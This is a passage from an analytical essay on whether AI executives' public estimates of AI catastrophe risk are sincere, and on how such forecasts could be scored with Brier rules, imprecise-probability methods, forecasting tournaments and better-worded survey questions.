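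The word "here" could mean that Altman was choosing a tone to suit the ministers, or only that he didn't want to sound gloomy. Coxon and Hubinger had also published their warnings in the meantime, which had changed the conversation. Some of what he said stayed the same. He told TMZ in July that the concentration of wealth and power was one of his greatest concerns. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), and he named the same danger in the September post. He had also claimed not to know the future before. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*, quotes him saying "No one knows what happens next" on a podcast a year before TMZ's question. His emphasis seems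 to vary with the audience, but there is no sign that his estimate does.

Amodei gave his 10–25% estimate on an investor's podcast and his 25% estimate to a political audience in Washington, so he wasn't giving frightening numbers only to people who already agreed with him. Hassabis has also been consistent across audiences, but so could an executive who had chosen "non-zero" strategically.

### Funding, share offerings and laws

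Altman's answers became more reassuring as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before the company existed, he said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Two months after ChatGPT's release, he spoke of "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*). By November 2023 he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and by July 2026 he was calling the odds "very low". This is the sequence we would expect if he used fear to attract money and then dropped it when it became inconvenient.

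We would expect the same sequence if he had changed his mind. In those years he saw models that mostly did what their users asked, which is some evidence about the risk, though not necessarily about the risk from far more capable systems. The sequence also has exceptions. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, when OpenAI was already a large business, and his warnings became more serious in September 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares.

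Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, sees a clearer change in what executives said about jobs. In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he says they spent months predicting the end of white-collar work, then reversed themselves in the spring of 2026, around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about going public. Altman said he was glad to have been wrong. But Newport says the companies then talked more about AI that improves itself and escapes control. A wish to calm investors might explain the reversal on jobs, but it can't easily explain why warnings about losing control became more frequent.

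Amodei gave no number in September, as Anthropic's share offering approached, and what he says after the offering will be a rough test of why. Companies usually restrict what they say for about 25 days after listing, which for Anthropic means until mid-December. If lawyers were the reason he gave no number, he should be willing to give one again in 2027. If he still declines then, the offering probably wasn't the main reason.

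There is less evidence about pending laws. Altman described the probability as "very low" while in Washington to meet lawmakers and Trump administration officials about AI policy, when a reassuring answer was convenient. A listener could learn something from that answer only by comparing it with his answer to the same question in a month when he wasn't trying to persuade officials.

### Private words and court records

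Musk sued OpenAI and Altman over the company's change from a non-profit to a profit-making business. The trial, which began in Oakland in April 2026, offered a rare chance to compare executives' public and private words. Roytburg (2026) reported that Musk told the jury on his first day of testimony that AI "could kill us all", but the report gives no probability. The judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), so they had little reason to ask Altman for his odds under oath, although that would have been the trial's most useful question for this comparison.

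The trial did reveal differences between public and private words on other subjects. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a private journal about aspiring to $1 billion and called the company's non-profit mission "a lie". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no". If she is right, listeners have reason to be more suspicious of his reassurances about safety, but her testimony doesn't show what he thinks the risk of extinction is. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and its verdict doesn't show this either.

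In a June 2015 email that became public through the litigation, Altman wrote to Musk about a letter calling for regulation of AI. He suggested that they "wait for this to get going", referring to their new laboratory, before he released the letter, and he offered to leave Musk's name off. The email shows that Altman was strategic about when to speak about the danger. It isn't evidence that he was hiding his beliefs, because he had already published his fears about superhuman AI that February.

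No private estimate from Altman, Amodei or Hassabis has surfaced that contradicts what he has said in public. Coxon's accusation that executives are more frightened in private still has no example to support it. One dated message in which an executive gave a colleague a probability would be better evidence than everything else in this comparison.

### Refusing loose bounds

Someone who doesn't know a probability may still know some limits on it. A person who can't choose between 0.01% and 5% can still say "below 5%". Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. This is a loose upper limit on the probability of an unprecedented event, and readers don't have to take it as a measurement.

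Altman declined to give TMZ even a range, though he would hardly call a 50% chance "very low", and probably not a 30% chance. This is the best evidence that he was avoiding a number rather than lacking one, though a hurried exchange with a reporter is a bad place to work out an upper limit. He may also have worried that a headline would use only the top of his range, as reporters often do with Musk's "10% to 20%". That worry would be reasonable, but withholding a range because of how people will report it is still strategic.

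Hassabis has named no limits either. An interviewer could find out how much more he is willing to say by asking whether the risk is above 1% or below 50%. Khan went from "optimist" to 15% after one follow-up question. Amodei has already given both limits with his range of 10–25%.

### Whether a high number is publicity

Critics of Amodei suspect the opposite, that he gains by making AI sound dangerous. Newport calls this "doom trolling" and suggests several motives. A company that may be building the most powerful tool in history can worry less about its current revenue. The talk attracts engineers who already believe AI will transform the world. It may also lead to regulations that large companies can afford and smaller competitors can't.

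Newport's best example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic said in 2026 was too dangerous for general release. He says the company briefed the White House and reporters on the danger, then announced about six weeks later that it could release the model with some added guardrails, which he considers minor and standard. A company that sincerely feared the model and then found safeguards it trusted would have done the same. To tell whether the fear was sincere, one would check whether the safeguards dealt with the specific dangers Anthropic had described.

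Some of the people who earn most from AI have said they aren't worried about it, which counts against the theory that frightening forecasts are good for business. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training large AI models, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that year that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The comparison isn't perfect, because Nvidia and Microsoft were already very profitable, while a young laboratory has to persuade investors that it will build something extraordinary. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill aimed at the largest models, which is also hard to reconcile with the theory about regulation.

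Amodei's record on the five tests doesn't look much like a publicity campaign either, since he kept giving roughly the same range when Anthropic no longer needed the attention. Newport himself thinks Silicon Valley's culture explains more than any of the commercial motives. He thinks people there have talked about machines replacing humanity for so long that they didn't realise how it would sound elsewhere. He takes the fact that they "terrified the whole country" as a sign that there was no clever plan.

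Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is a convenient way for executives to avoid addressing the damage AI already does, whatever they believe. That may be true, but it applies equally to sincere warnings, so it can't help a listener decide whether 25% is an honest estimate.

### When speakers convince themselves

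These tests are meant to detect a difference between what executives believe and what they say, so they can't detect an executive whose interests have already shaped the belief. In *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment* (2009), the accounting researcher David Piercey found that people with a reason to want a particular conclusion skewed their probability judgments towards it more when they gave them in words than in numbers.

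A likely explanation is that self-interested shifts in belief are harder to notice when the belief is held in words rather than numbers. An executive who goes from 10% to 2% without new evidence may wonder why the number changed, but one who thinks of the risk as "low" can make the same shift without changing the word. Someone whose fortune depends on continuing to build AI could therefore grow steadily less worried over several years while honestly giving the same answer throughout.

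An executive can deceive themselves into a vague, more comfortable belief that reflects their interests rather than the evidence. This vagueness isn't quite honest imprecision, but it isn't strategic in the usual sense either, because the executive isn't hiding a sharper belief. They would use the same vague word in private emails as in public, and would give the same answer under oath. Safety researchers who have built careers on the danger can deceive themselves in the other direction. Writing down a number every year, even without publishing it, would at least make people notice when their estimate had changed and ask what evidence had changed it.

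## Scoring the statements already made

Comparing old forecasts with what happened is the usual way to catch errors forecasters don't notice in themselves. Weather forecasters can do it every day. For AI catastrophe, the comparison provides very little information, even in the simplest case.

Suppose three executives had each stated a probability in December 2026 that AI would cause a catastrophe within ten years, and had agreed on what would count as one. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

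| Stated probability | Score if no catastrophe happens | Score if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

If the decade passes quietly, the score for 1% will be 100 times better than the score for 10% and 625 times better than the score for 25%. But a quiet decade would be only weak evidence for the lowest estimate, because all three executives thought it was the most likely outcome. The one who said 1% gave it a 99% chance and the one who said 10% gave it a 90% chance, so it would favour 1% over 10% by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. A listener who found these two executives equally credible in 2026 should favour the lower estimate by about 52 to 48 in 2036. If the same two forecasts were repeated every decade, the evidence would take more than 300 quiet years to reach 20 to 1.

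Luck also matters more than skill. If the true risk was 10%, an executive who said 1% would still get a better score than one who said 10% nine times out of ten. The executive who said 10% would do better on average (0.090 versus 0.098, where lower is better), but only because of the one time in ten when the catastrophe happens.

It takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from people who made some lucky guesses, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. An executive's p(doom) answers only one question. Collecting answers from more executives wouldn't help much, because they are all forecasting the same event.

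### Forecasts without a period

A scorer also needs to know when a forecast's period ends. Hubinger's "above 10%" covers the decade to September 2036. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, because a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives a 90% chance of surviving all ten. A constant risk is doubtful here, since Hubinger was worried about future AI, not existing models. If most of the danger comes after 2032, six years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence against the forecast. A scorer who used Shendruk's 2030 deadline would score the forecast more than five years early.

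Nobody can convert Amodei's 25% into a yearly risk, because he gave no period for it. It comes to 5.6% a year if he meant five years, 2.8% if he meant ten and 0.3% if he meant a century. The five-year figure is more than five times the yearly risk implied by a 10% chance over a decade, and the century figure is less than a third of it. In 2036 he could truthfully say that he had meant the risk of catastrophe by 2050.

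### Scoring a range

A range is hard to score even with a clear event and deadline. The table assumes both for the sake of argument and scores each of four answers at the low and high ends of its range.

| Answer | No catastrophe, low end | No catastrophe, high end | Catastrophe, low end | Catastrophe, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 10–25% | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.81 | 0.5625 |
| Mann, 0–10% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.81 |
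| Shear, 5–50% | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.9025 | 0.25 |
| "not zero" | almost 0 | 1 | almost 1 | 0 |

A speaker who can choose either end of a range afterwards will pick the low end if nothing happens and the high end if a catastrophe does. Amodei would then score 0.01 after a quiet decade and 0.5625 after a catastrophe. An executive who said "not zero" could claim a nearly perfect score in either case.

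Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, examined a version of the Brier score that allows this choice. They pointed out that a forecast of 0 to 100% then beats every range that excludes both 0% and 100%, though it contains no information.

An obvious fix is to penalize wide ranges by adding the width of the range to the score at its more favourable end. Amodei's range would then score 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 after a decade without catastrophe and 0.5625 + 0.15 = 0.71 after a catastrophe. A flat 17.5% would score 0.03 and 0.68. Someone who honestly believed 10–25% would therefore do better in either case by stating 17.5%, so the rule penalizes honest imprecision.

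When a forecast is a single number, the Brier score rewards honesty, because a person who believes 10% gets the best expected score only by saying 10%. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous rule that gives each range a single score can be strictly proper.

Amodei's range of 10–25% illustrates why. Suppose a rule uses the ordinary Brier score for single numbers, where lower is better, and gives his range a score of 0.03 after a decade without a catastrophe. A forecast of 17.3% would also score 0.03 in that case, and 0.68 after a catastrophe. If the rule gives the range 0.68 or more after a catastrophe, someone who believes the range loses nothing by saying 17.3%. If it gives the range less than 0.68, someone who believes exactly 17.3% does better by announcing the range. Either way, the rule gives one of these people no reason to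 state their actual belief.

The result also matters to philosophers who defend ranges of belief, such as Jim Joyce. He holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and also that a rational belief can be a range. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that these two views are incompatible, using a slightly more general form of the theorem, which Seidenfeld and colleagues had published in 2012.

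Seidenfeld and colleagues offer a way round their own theorem, which is to score the two ends of the range separately and never add the scores. This works for a cautious speaker who judges each possible answer by its worst expected score. The score for the low end adds a penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen, so the speaker's worst case is that the event is as unlikely as they think it could be. The best answer in that case is their true lower limit. The score for the high end adds the penalty if the event does happen, which gives the speaker a reason to state their true upper limit.

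This method encourages forecasters to report their ranges honestly, but it doesn't determine who forecast better. It ranks forecasts by one end of the range and uses the other end only to break ties. After a decade without a catastrophe, Shear's 5–50% would score better than Amodei's 10–25% on the low end and worse on the high end. The method encourages honesty equally well whichever end comes first, so a scorer could put either man ahead by choosing the order.

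*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) argues that whoever will use a range should tell the forecaster beforehand how they intend to deal with the indecision in it. It is too late to do that for a range Amodei gave on a podcast in 2023.

### Why survivors reward the lowest number

People can score a forecast of extinction only if they survive. If 100 planets like this one each had a true 10% chance of extinction in the coming decade, people would survive on about 90 of them. On each of those planets, people who looked up the old interviews would find that whoever said 0% had forecast best, even though whoever said 10% had given the correct probability.

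Anyone ranking extinction forecasts in 2036 would therefore put Andreessen's 0% at the top, however large the danger had been. Survivors couldn't have observed anything but survival, so it is debatable whether they should count it as evidence at all. The dispute hardly matters here, because survival would favour a 1% forecast over a 10% forecast by at most 1.1 to 1.

If a catastrophe left survivors, they could still score the forecasts. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, a forecast of 1% would get a Brier score of 0.9801 and a forecast of 10% would get 0.81. The disaster would favour the 10% forecast over the 1% forecast by 10 to 1, and it would take about 24 decades without a catastrophe to cancel that out. A forecast of 0% would get the worst possible Brier score, and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, another common way to score forecasts.

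Survivors can also observe smaller losses, which may happen sooner and more often. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from these. The AI forecasting project he describes covers losses of at least a billion pounds or a thousand lives.

### What precision is worth when people know the outcome

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tells this story before testing how much information forecasts lose when they become less precise.

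The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. They sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories, replaced each one with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast below 33% becomes 16.7%. If a forecaster gave 2% to something that didn't happen, their score would worsen from 0.0004 to 0.028.

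The table gives the median increase in the Brier score. The seven categories are those US intelligence agencies use for phrases such as "very unlikely". The three categories correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and the two categories to verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
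|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% each year, lost by far the most accuracy in percentage terms when their forecasts were put into vague categories, partly because their original error scores were so low that a small absolute increase could double them. Even so, the categories discarded the most information from the best forecasters, and "not zero" is vaguer than any of these categories.

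The results for small probabilities are more mixed. Jeffrey Friedman, who co-wrote the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. This was clearly true of superforecasters, whose median score got 32% worse when Friedman and colleagues replaced forecasts below about 14% with a single midpoint. For forecasters as a whole, the same change improved the median score by 0.5%, though it made the average 3.4% worse. Most forecasters' distinctions between, say, 2% and 9% apparently contained little information.

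It is unclear which group AI executives would resemble. Education and mathematical fluency didn't predict who could use fine distinctions well, but practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability did, so executives could probably learn to do the same. The main limitation is that participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. None of the results show that anyone can usefully distinguish 3% from 6% for an unprecedented event ten years away.

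### Smaller and earlier forecasts

Executives also make predictions about jobs and technology, which can be checked sooner than predictions of catastrophe. In May 2026, Altman admitted that he had been wrong about jobs and said he had expected far more white-collar positions to have disappeared by then (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*). SiliconANGLE reports that he also admitted society and the economy were taking longer to adapt to AI than he had first thought.

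Neither prediction came with a probability, so neither has a Brier score, but in both cases Altman expected change sooner than it came. One listener could conclude that he overestimates AI and that the risk of extinction is even lower than he thinks, while another could decide that he is poor at predicting AI's effects and give his "very low" less weight.

The best evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run risk comes from the tournament on threats to humanity that began in 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was written, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute compared participants' accuracy on these with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

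One of the questions was what year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, far more than a decade without a catastrophe could favour a 1% forecast over a 10% one. But climate experts were less accurate than superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen, and overall experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

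Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. An executive who dismisses every danger could build an impressive short-run record in the same way. The next group of questions won't resolve until 2030, and 38 answers are too few to rule out a modest link between short-run and long-run accuracy.

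Choosing better short-term questions may not help much either. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up project with 22 people who were either worried about AI, with an average estimate of about 25%, or sceptical, at about 0.1%. They looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. On average, they expected even the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

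### Predicting other people's forecasts

Researchers have also looked for ways to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to try to forecast accurately, the best strategy is to do the same.

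A test of the method used questions whose answers arrived quickly. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some could win $100 for being closest to the outcome, and others for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery. The median errors of the first two groups were 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average error. The control group's own median was 0.34 below that average, because some very bad forecasts had raised the average. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcome.

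The method can fail if people agree for the wrong reasons. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, or do none and say zero. The paper's solution is to include at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious. A bias that everyone shares is harder to remove, because a forecaster who notices it still scores best by matching the others' biased answers.

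Secret information is a particular problem with executives. Someone who knows something the other group doesn't has a reason to leave it out of their estimate. The paper suggests using large teams, since if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help with an unpublished test result at OpenAI, which is the kind of knowledge that would make Altman's estimate worth having.

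*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends reciprocal scoring for dangers to humanity, because outcomes arrive slowly. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They may have had better judgment generally, or people with conventional views may find it easier to guess what others think. In their recorded answers, none of the executives predicts anyone else's estimate, so nobody can apply the method to those answers now.

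### Checking answers against each other

A scorer can find some mistakes before the outcome is known. Suppose an executive gives a 60% chance that AI will kill a million people by 2036 and, in another interview, a 70% chance that it won't, which adds up to 130%. The two Brier scores total 0.65 if the disaster happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. A rival who said 45% and 55% would score 0.605 and 0.405, which is lower, and therefore better, by 0.045 in both cases. Seidenfeld and colleagues use these percentages to illustrate a general result, that for any set of inconsistent probabilities there is a consistent set that scores better whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that the result also holds for many scoring rules besides Brier's.

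The executives' statements are hard to check for consistency. Musk gave the same 10% to 20% for AI ending humanity and for the broader event of AI "going bad". He could consistently believe 10% for the first and 20% for the second, so we can't tell from the range whether his beliefs conflict. "Not zero" contradicts only an estimate of zero. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an executive who gives extinction 0% and survival 100% is consistent.

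Asking for the same probability in two formats would be a tougher test. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, wrote that the size of the difference had surprised the team and guessed it would be smaller among experts and superforecasters. An executive who said 1% to one interviewer and "one in a million" to another might not notice the contradiction.

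### Which statements anyone can score

People can score a forecast without a deadline only if the event happens. If an AI catastrophe struck in 2031 and left survivors, they could give Amodei's 25% a score of 0.5625. Nobody could ever give it the 0.0625 for a catastrophe that didn't happen, because one still might. Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction if it came true, so people can score one only if its deadline passes first. Musk's 10% or 20% chance that AI ends humanity has no deadline, so nobody can ever score it.

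None of the executives' probabilities of catastrophe has a fixed scoring date. The list also includes Hubinger, a researcher, and two forecasts about AI's abilities for comparison. Hassabis's forecast of artificial general intelligence has a date and a probability, but the probability is 50%, which gets the same Brier score whether or not the forecast comes true.

| Statement | When someone could score it | Score or obstacle |
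|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, about 50% for artificial general intelligence by 2030 | end of 2030 | 0.25 either way, if people agree on a definition |
| Altman, "very surprised" if AI can't do things beyond human ability by 2030 | end of 2030 | right or wrong only, because it has no number |
| Hubinger, above 10% for extinction within a decade | September 2036 | at least 0.01 if people survive, but no exact score without an upper limit |
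| Legg, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction | a year after human-level AI arrives | 0.0025 to 0.25 if people survive and agree on when that year began |
| Amodei, 25% for things going "really, really badly" | only after a catastrophe with survivors | 0.5625, if people agree that it counts |
| Amodei, 10–25% for civilisation going catastrophically wrong | only after a catastrophe with survivors | 0.5625 to 0.81 |
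| Mann, 0 to 10% for an existential or extremely bad outcome | only after a catastrophe with survivors | 0.81 to 1 |
| Musk, 10% to 20% for AI "going bad" | only after a catastrophe with survivors | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Musk, 10% or 20% for AI ending humanity | never | extinction with no deadline |
| Altman, "very low" | never | extinction with no number or deadline |
| Hassabis and Ibrahim, "non-zero" and "not zero" | never | compatible with any outcome |
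| Pichai, "actually pretty high" | never | no number or deadline, and it describes the risk before people respond |
| LeCun, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | never | no deadline, and no probability for nuclear war |

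## Asking questions whose answers can be scored

AI executives' answers are unscorable partly because of the questions they are asked. TMZ's reporter asked Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity but gave no deadline or conditions, so nobody could have scored even an exact reply. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, its journalists ask almost every AI leader in private which AI risk worries them most, and nearly all name a killer pathogen. That is worth knowing, but a leader can answer the question without saying how likely the pathogen is.

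An interviewer, legislator or analyst can specify the event, deadline and conditions in advance and ask only for the probability. If the executive refuses to give one, the questioner can ask for upper and lower limits, then for a comparison with a known risk, and finally for an observable event that would change the answer.

### Event, deadline and conditions

A question should ask about an event that leaves people alive to score it and has a countable outcome, such as deaths or dollars of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which included questions about two well-defined disasters. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.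 The larger is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

An executive can still argue about what "caused by AI" means. If criminals use a chatbot to plan an attack, the company can blame the criminals. The questioner can say beforehand that misuse counts, or use the definition in California's SB 53, which includes expert-level help with certain weapons.

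If a question has a deadline, everyone knows when to score the answer. Executives can avoid being scored by talking about the long run or by accepting a deadline that falls after they retire. Asking for the probability of catastrophe by 2030 and again by 2050 makes this harder.

Written criteria also settle arguments afterwards. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. If LEAP had asked only whether a government would "restrict" an AI system, both sides could have claimed to be right.

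A question should state its conditions, because an executive may otherwise silently assume that everything goes well. LEAP asked for separate probabilities under a slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The rapid scenario is closer to what Altman has said he expects.

Executives usually evade the question by assuming that their company's safety work succeeds. An interviewer can then ask for the probability if it fails. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a good model. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how particular AI abilities and safeguards would change that risk. An executive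 who answered the same questions would reveal how much protection they expect from their company's safeguards.

Breaking the risk into steps can also show why people disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds p(doom) from four probabilities and invents values that roughly reproduce Amodei's and Musk's public estimates. The totals are similar, at 20% and 15%, but the second probability is 30% for Amodei and 80% for Musk. The paper says these values are its own illustrations, not the executives' views.

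### Forecasts that already have definitions

LEAP's median expert gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%, compared with 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. An executive who gave it a low probability would be disagreeing with most of these forecasters about something people could check fairly soon.

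The table gives forecasts for the larger one, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, no scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The last row comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Philip Tetlock in which leading AI models forecast disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the medians for 10 September. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

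Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) need to be cited with the date they were made, because the models rerun their forecasts weekly. That may be why Harford gave less than 5% for 2050 when the launch announcement gave 6%.

Even specialists fill in missing parts of other people's forecasts. The same announcement attributes to Amodei an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but it links to Axios' report of the September 2025 conference, where he mentioned neither extinction nor a time frame.

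Another group of experts gave much higher probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest probability was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical safety measures, the probability stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

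Experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% in LEAP and 21.5% in the Delphi study, which is about 70 times as high. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as any of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but did enough damage to meet the financial threshold. The Delphi results are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP's are medians.

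A definition of catastrophe that can be met by either deaths or financial losses implies a dollar value per death. That value is $100,000 in the Delphi scale, $20 million in SB 53 and $2 billion in LEAP's smaller disaster. A disaster will often reach the Delphi scale's financial threshold long before its death threshold, and LEAP's death threshold long before its financial one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to their scale could move some risks across the 10% line. An interviewer can avoid the problem by asking only about deaths.

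A headline can still leave out a careful definition. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported the Delphi study under a headline saying that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The experts had given about a one-in-five chance that such capabilities would cause a catastrophe, which is different from the share of experts who think AI could develop them.

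### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in wording can shift even experts' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and randomly gave them different versions of some questions. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

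A second group estimated the probability of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. This is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome itself, but the answers were higher, with a median of 10% and an average of 19.4%. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A third group saw the original question with a 100-year limit, which hardly changed the answers (median 5%, average 14.4%).

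The effect on dates was larger. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but it didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116, even though an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so the change of word may not account for the whole 69-year gap.

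The answers also depended on whether the question asked for a date or a probability. Researchers who estimated the chance that machines could do every task by a given year gave a 50% chance 34 years out, while those who named the year for a given chance put the 50% point 17 years out.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how hard it is to compare surveys that differ in several ways. Its survey of a Harvard audience adapted the first extinction question, and the average answer before the talk was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' average. But the audience had chosen to attend, the question specified that AI development was "unimpeded", and participants picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys.

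Wording can affect answers even when everyone is given the same definition. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and defined artificial general intelligence for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A company could make experts seem more or less worried by choosing which result to quote, and either quote would be accurate.

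Anyone comparing companies should therefore ask each one exactly the same question. Members of the US Congress can do this by sending written questions after a hearing, which also gives executives time to think. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger points out that economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and suggests tracking forecasts of existential risk in the same way. If legislators asked every year, people would notice when a company changed its estimate.

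### When the executive won't give a number

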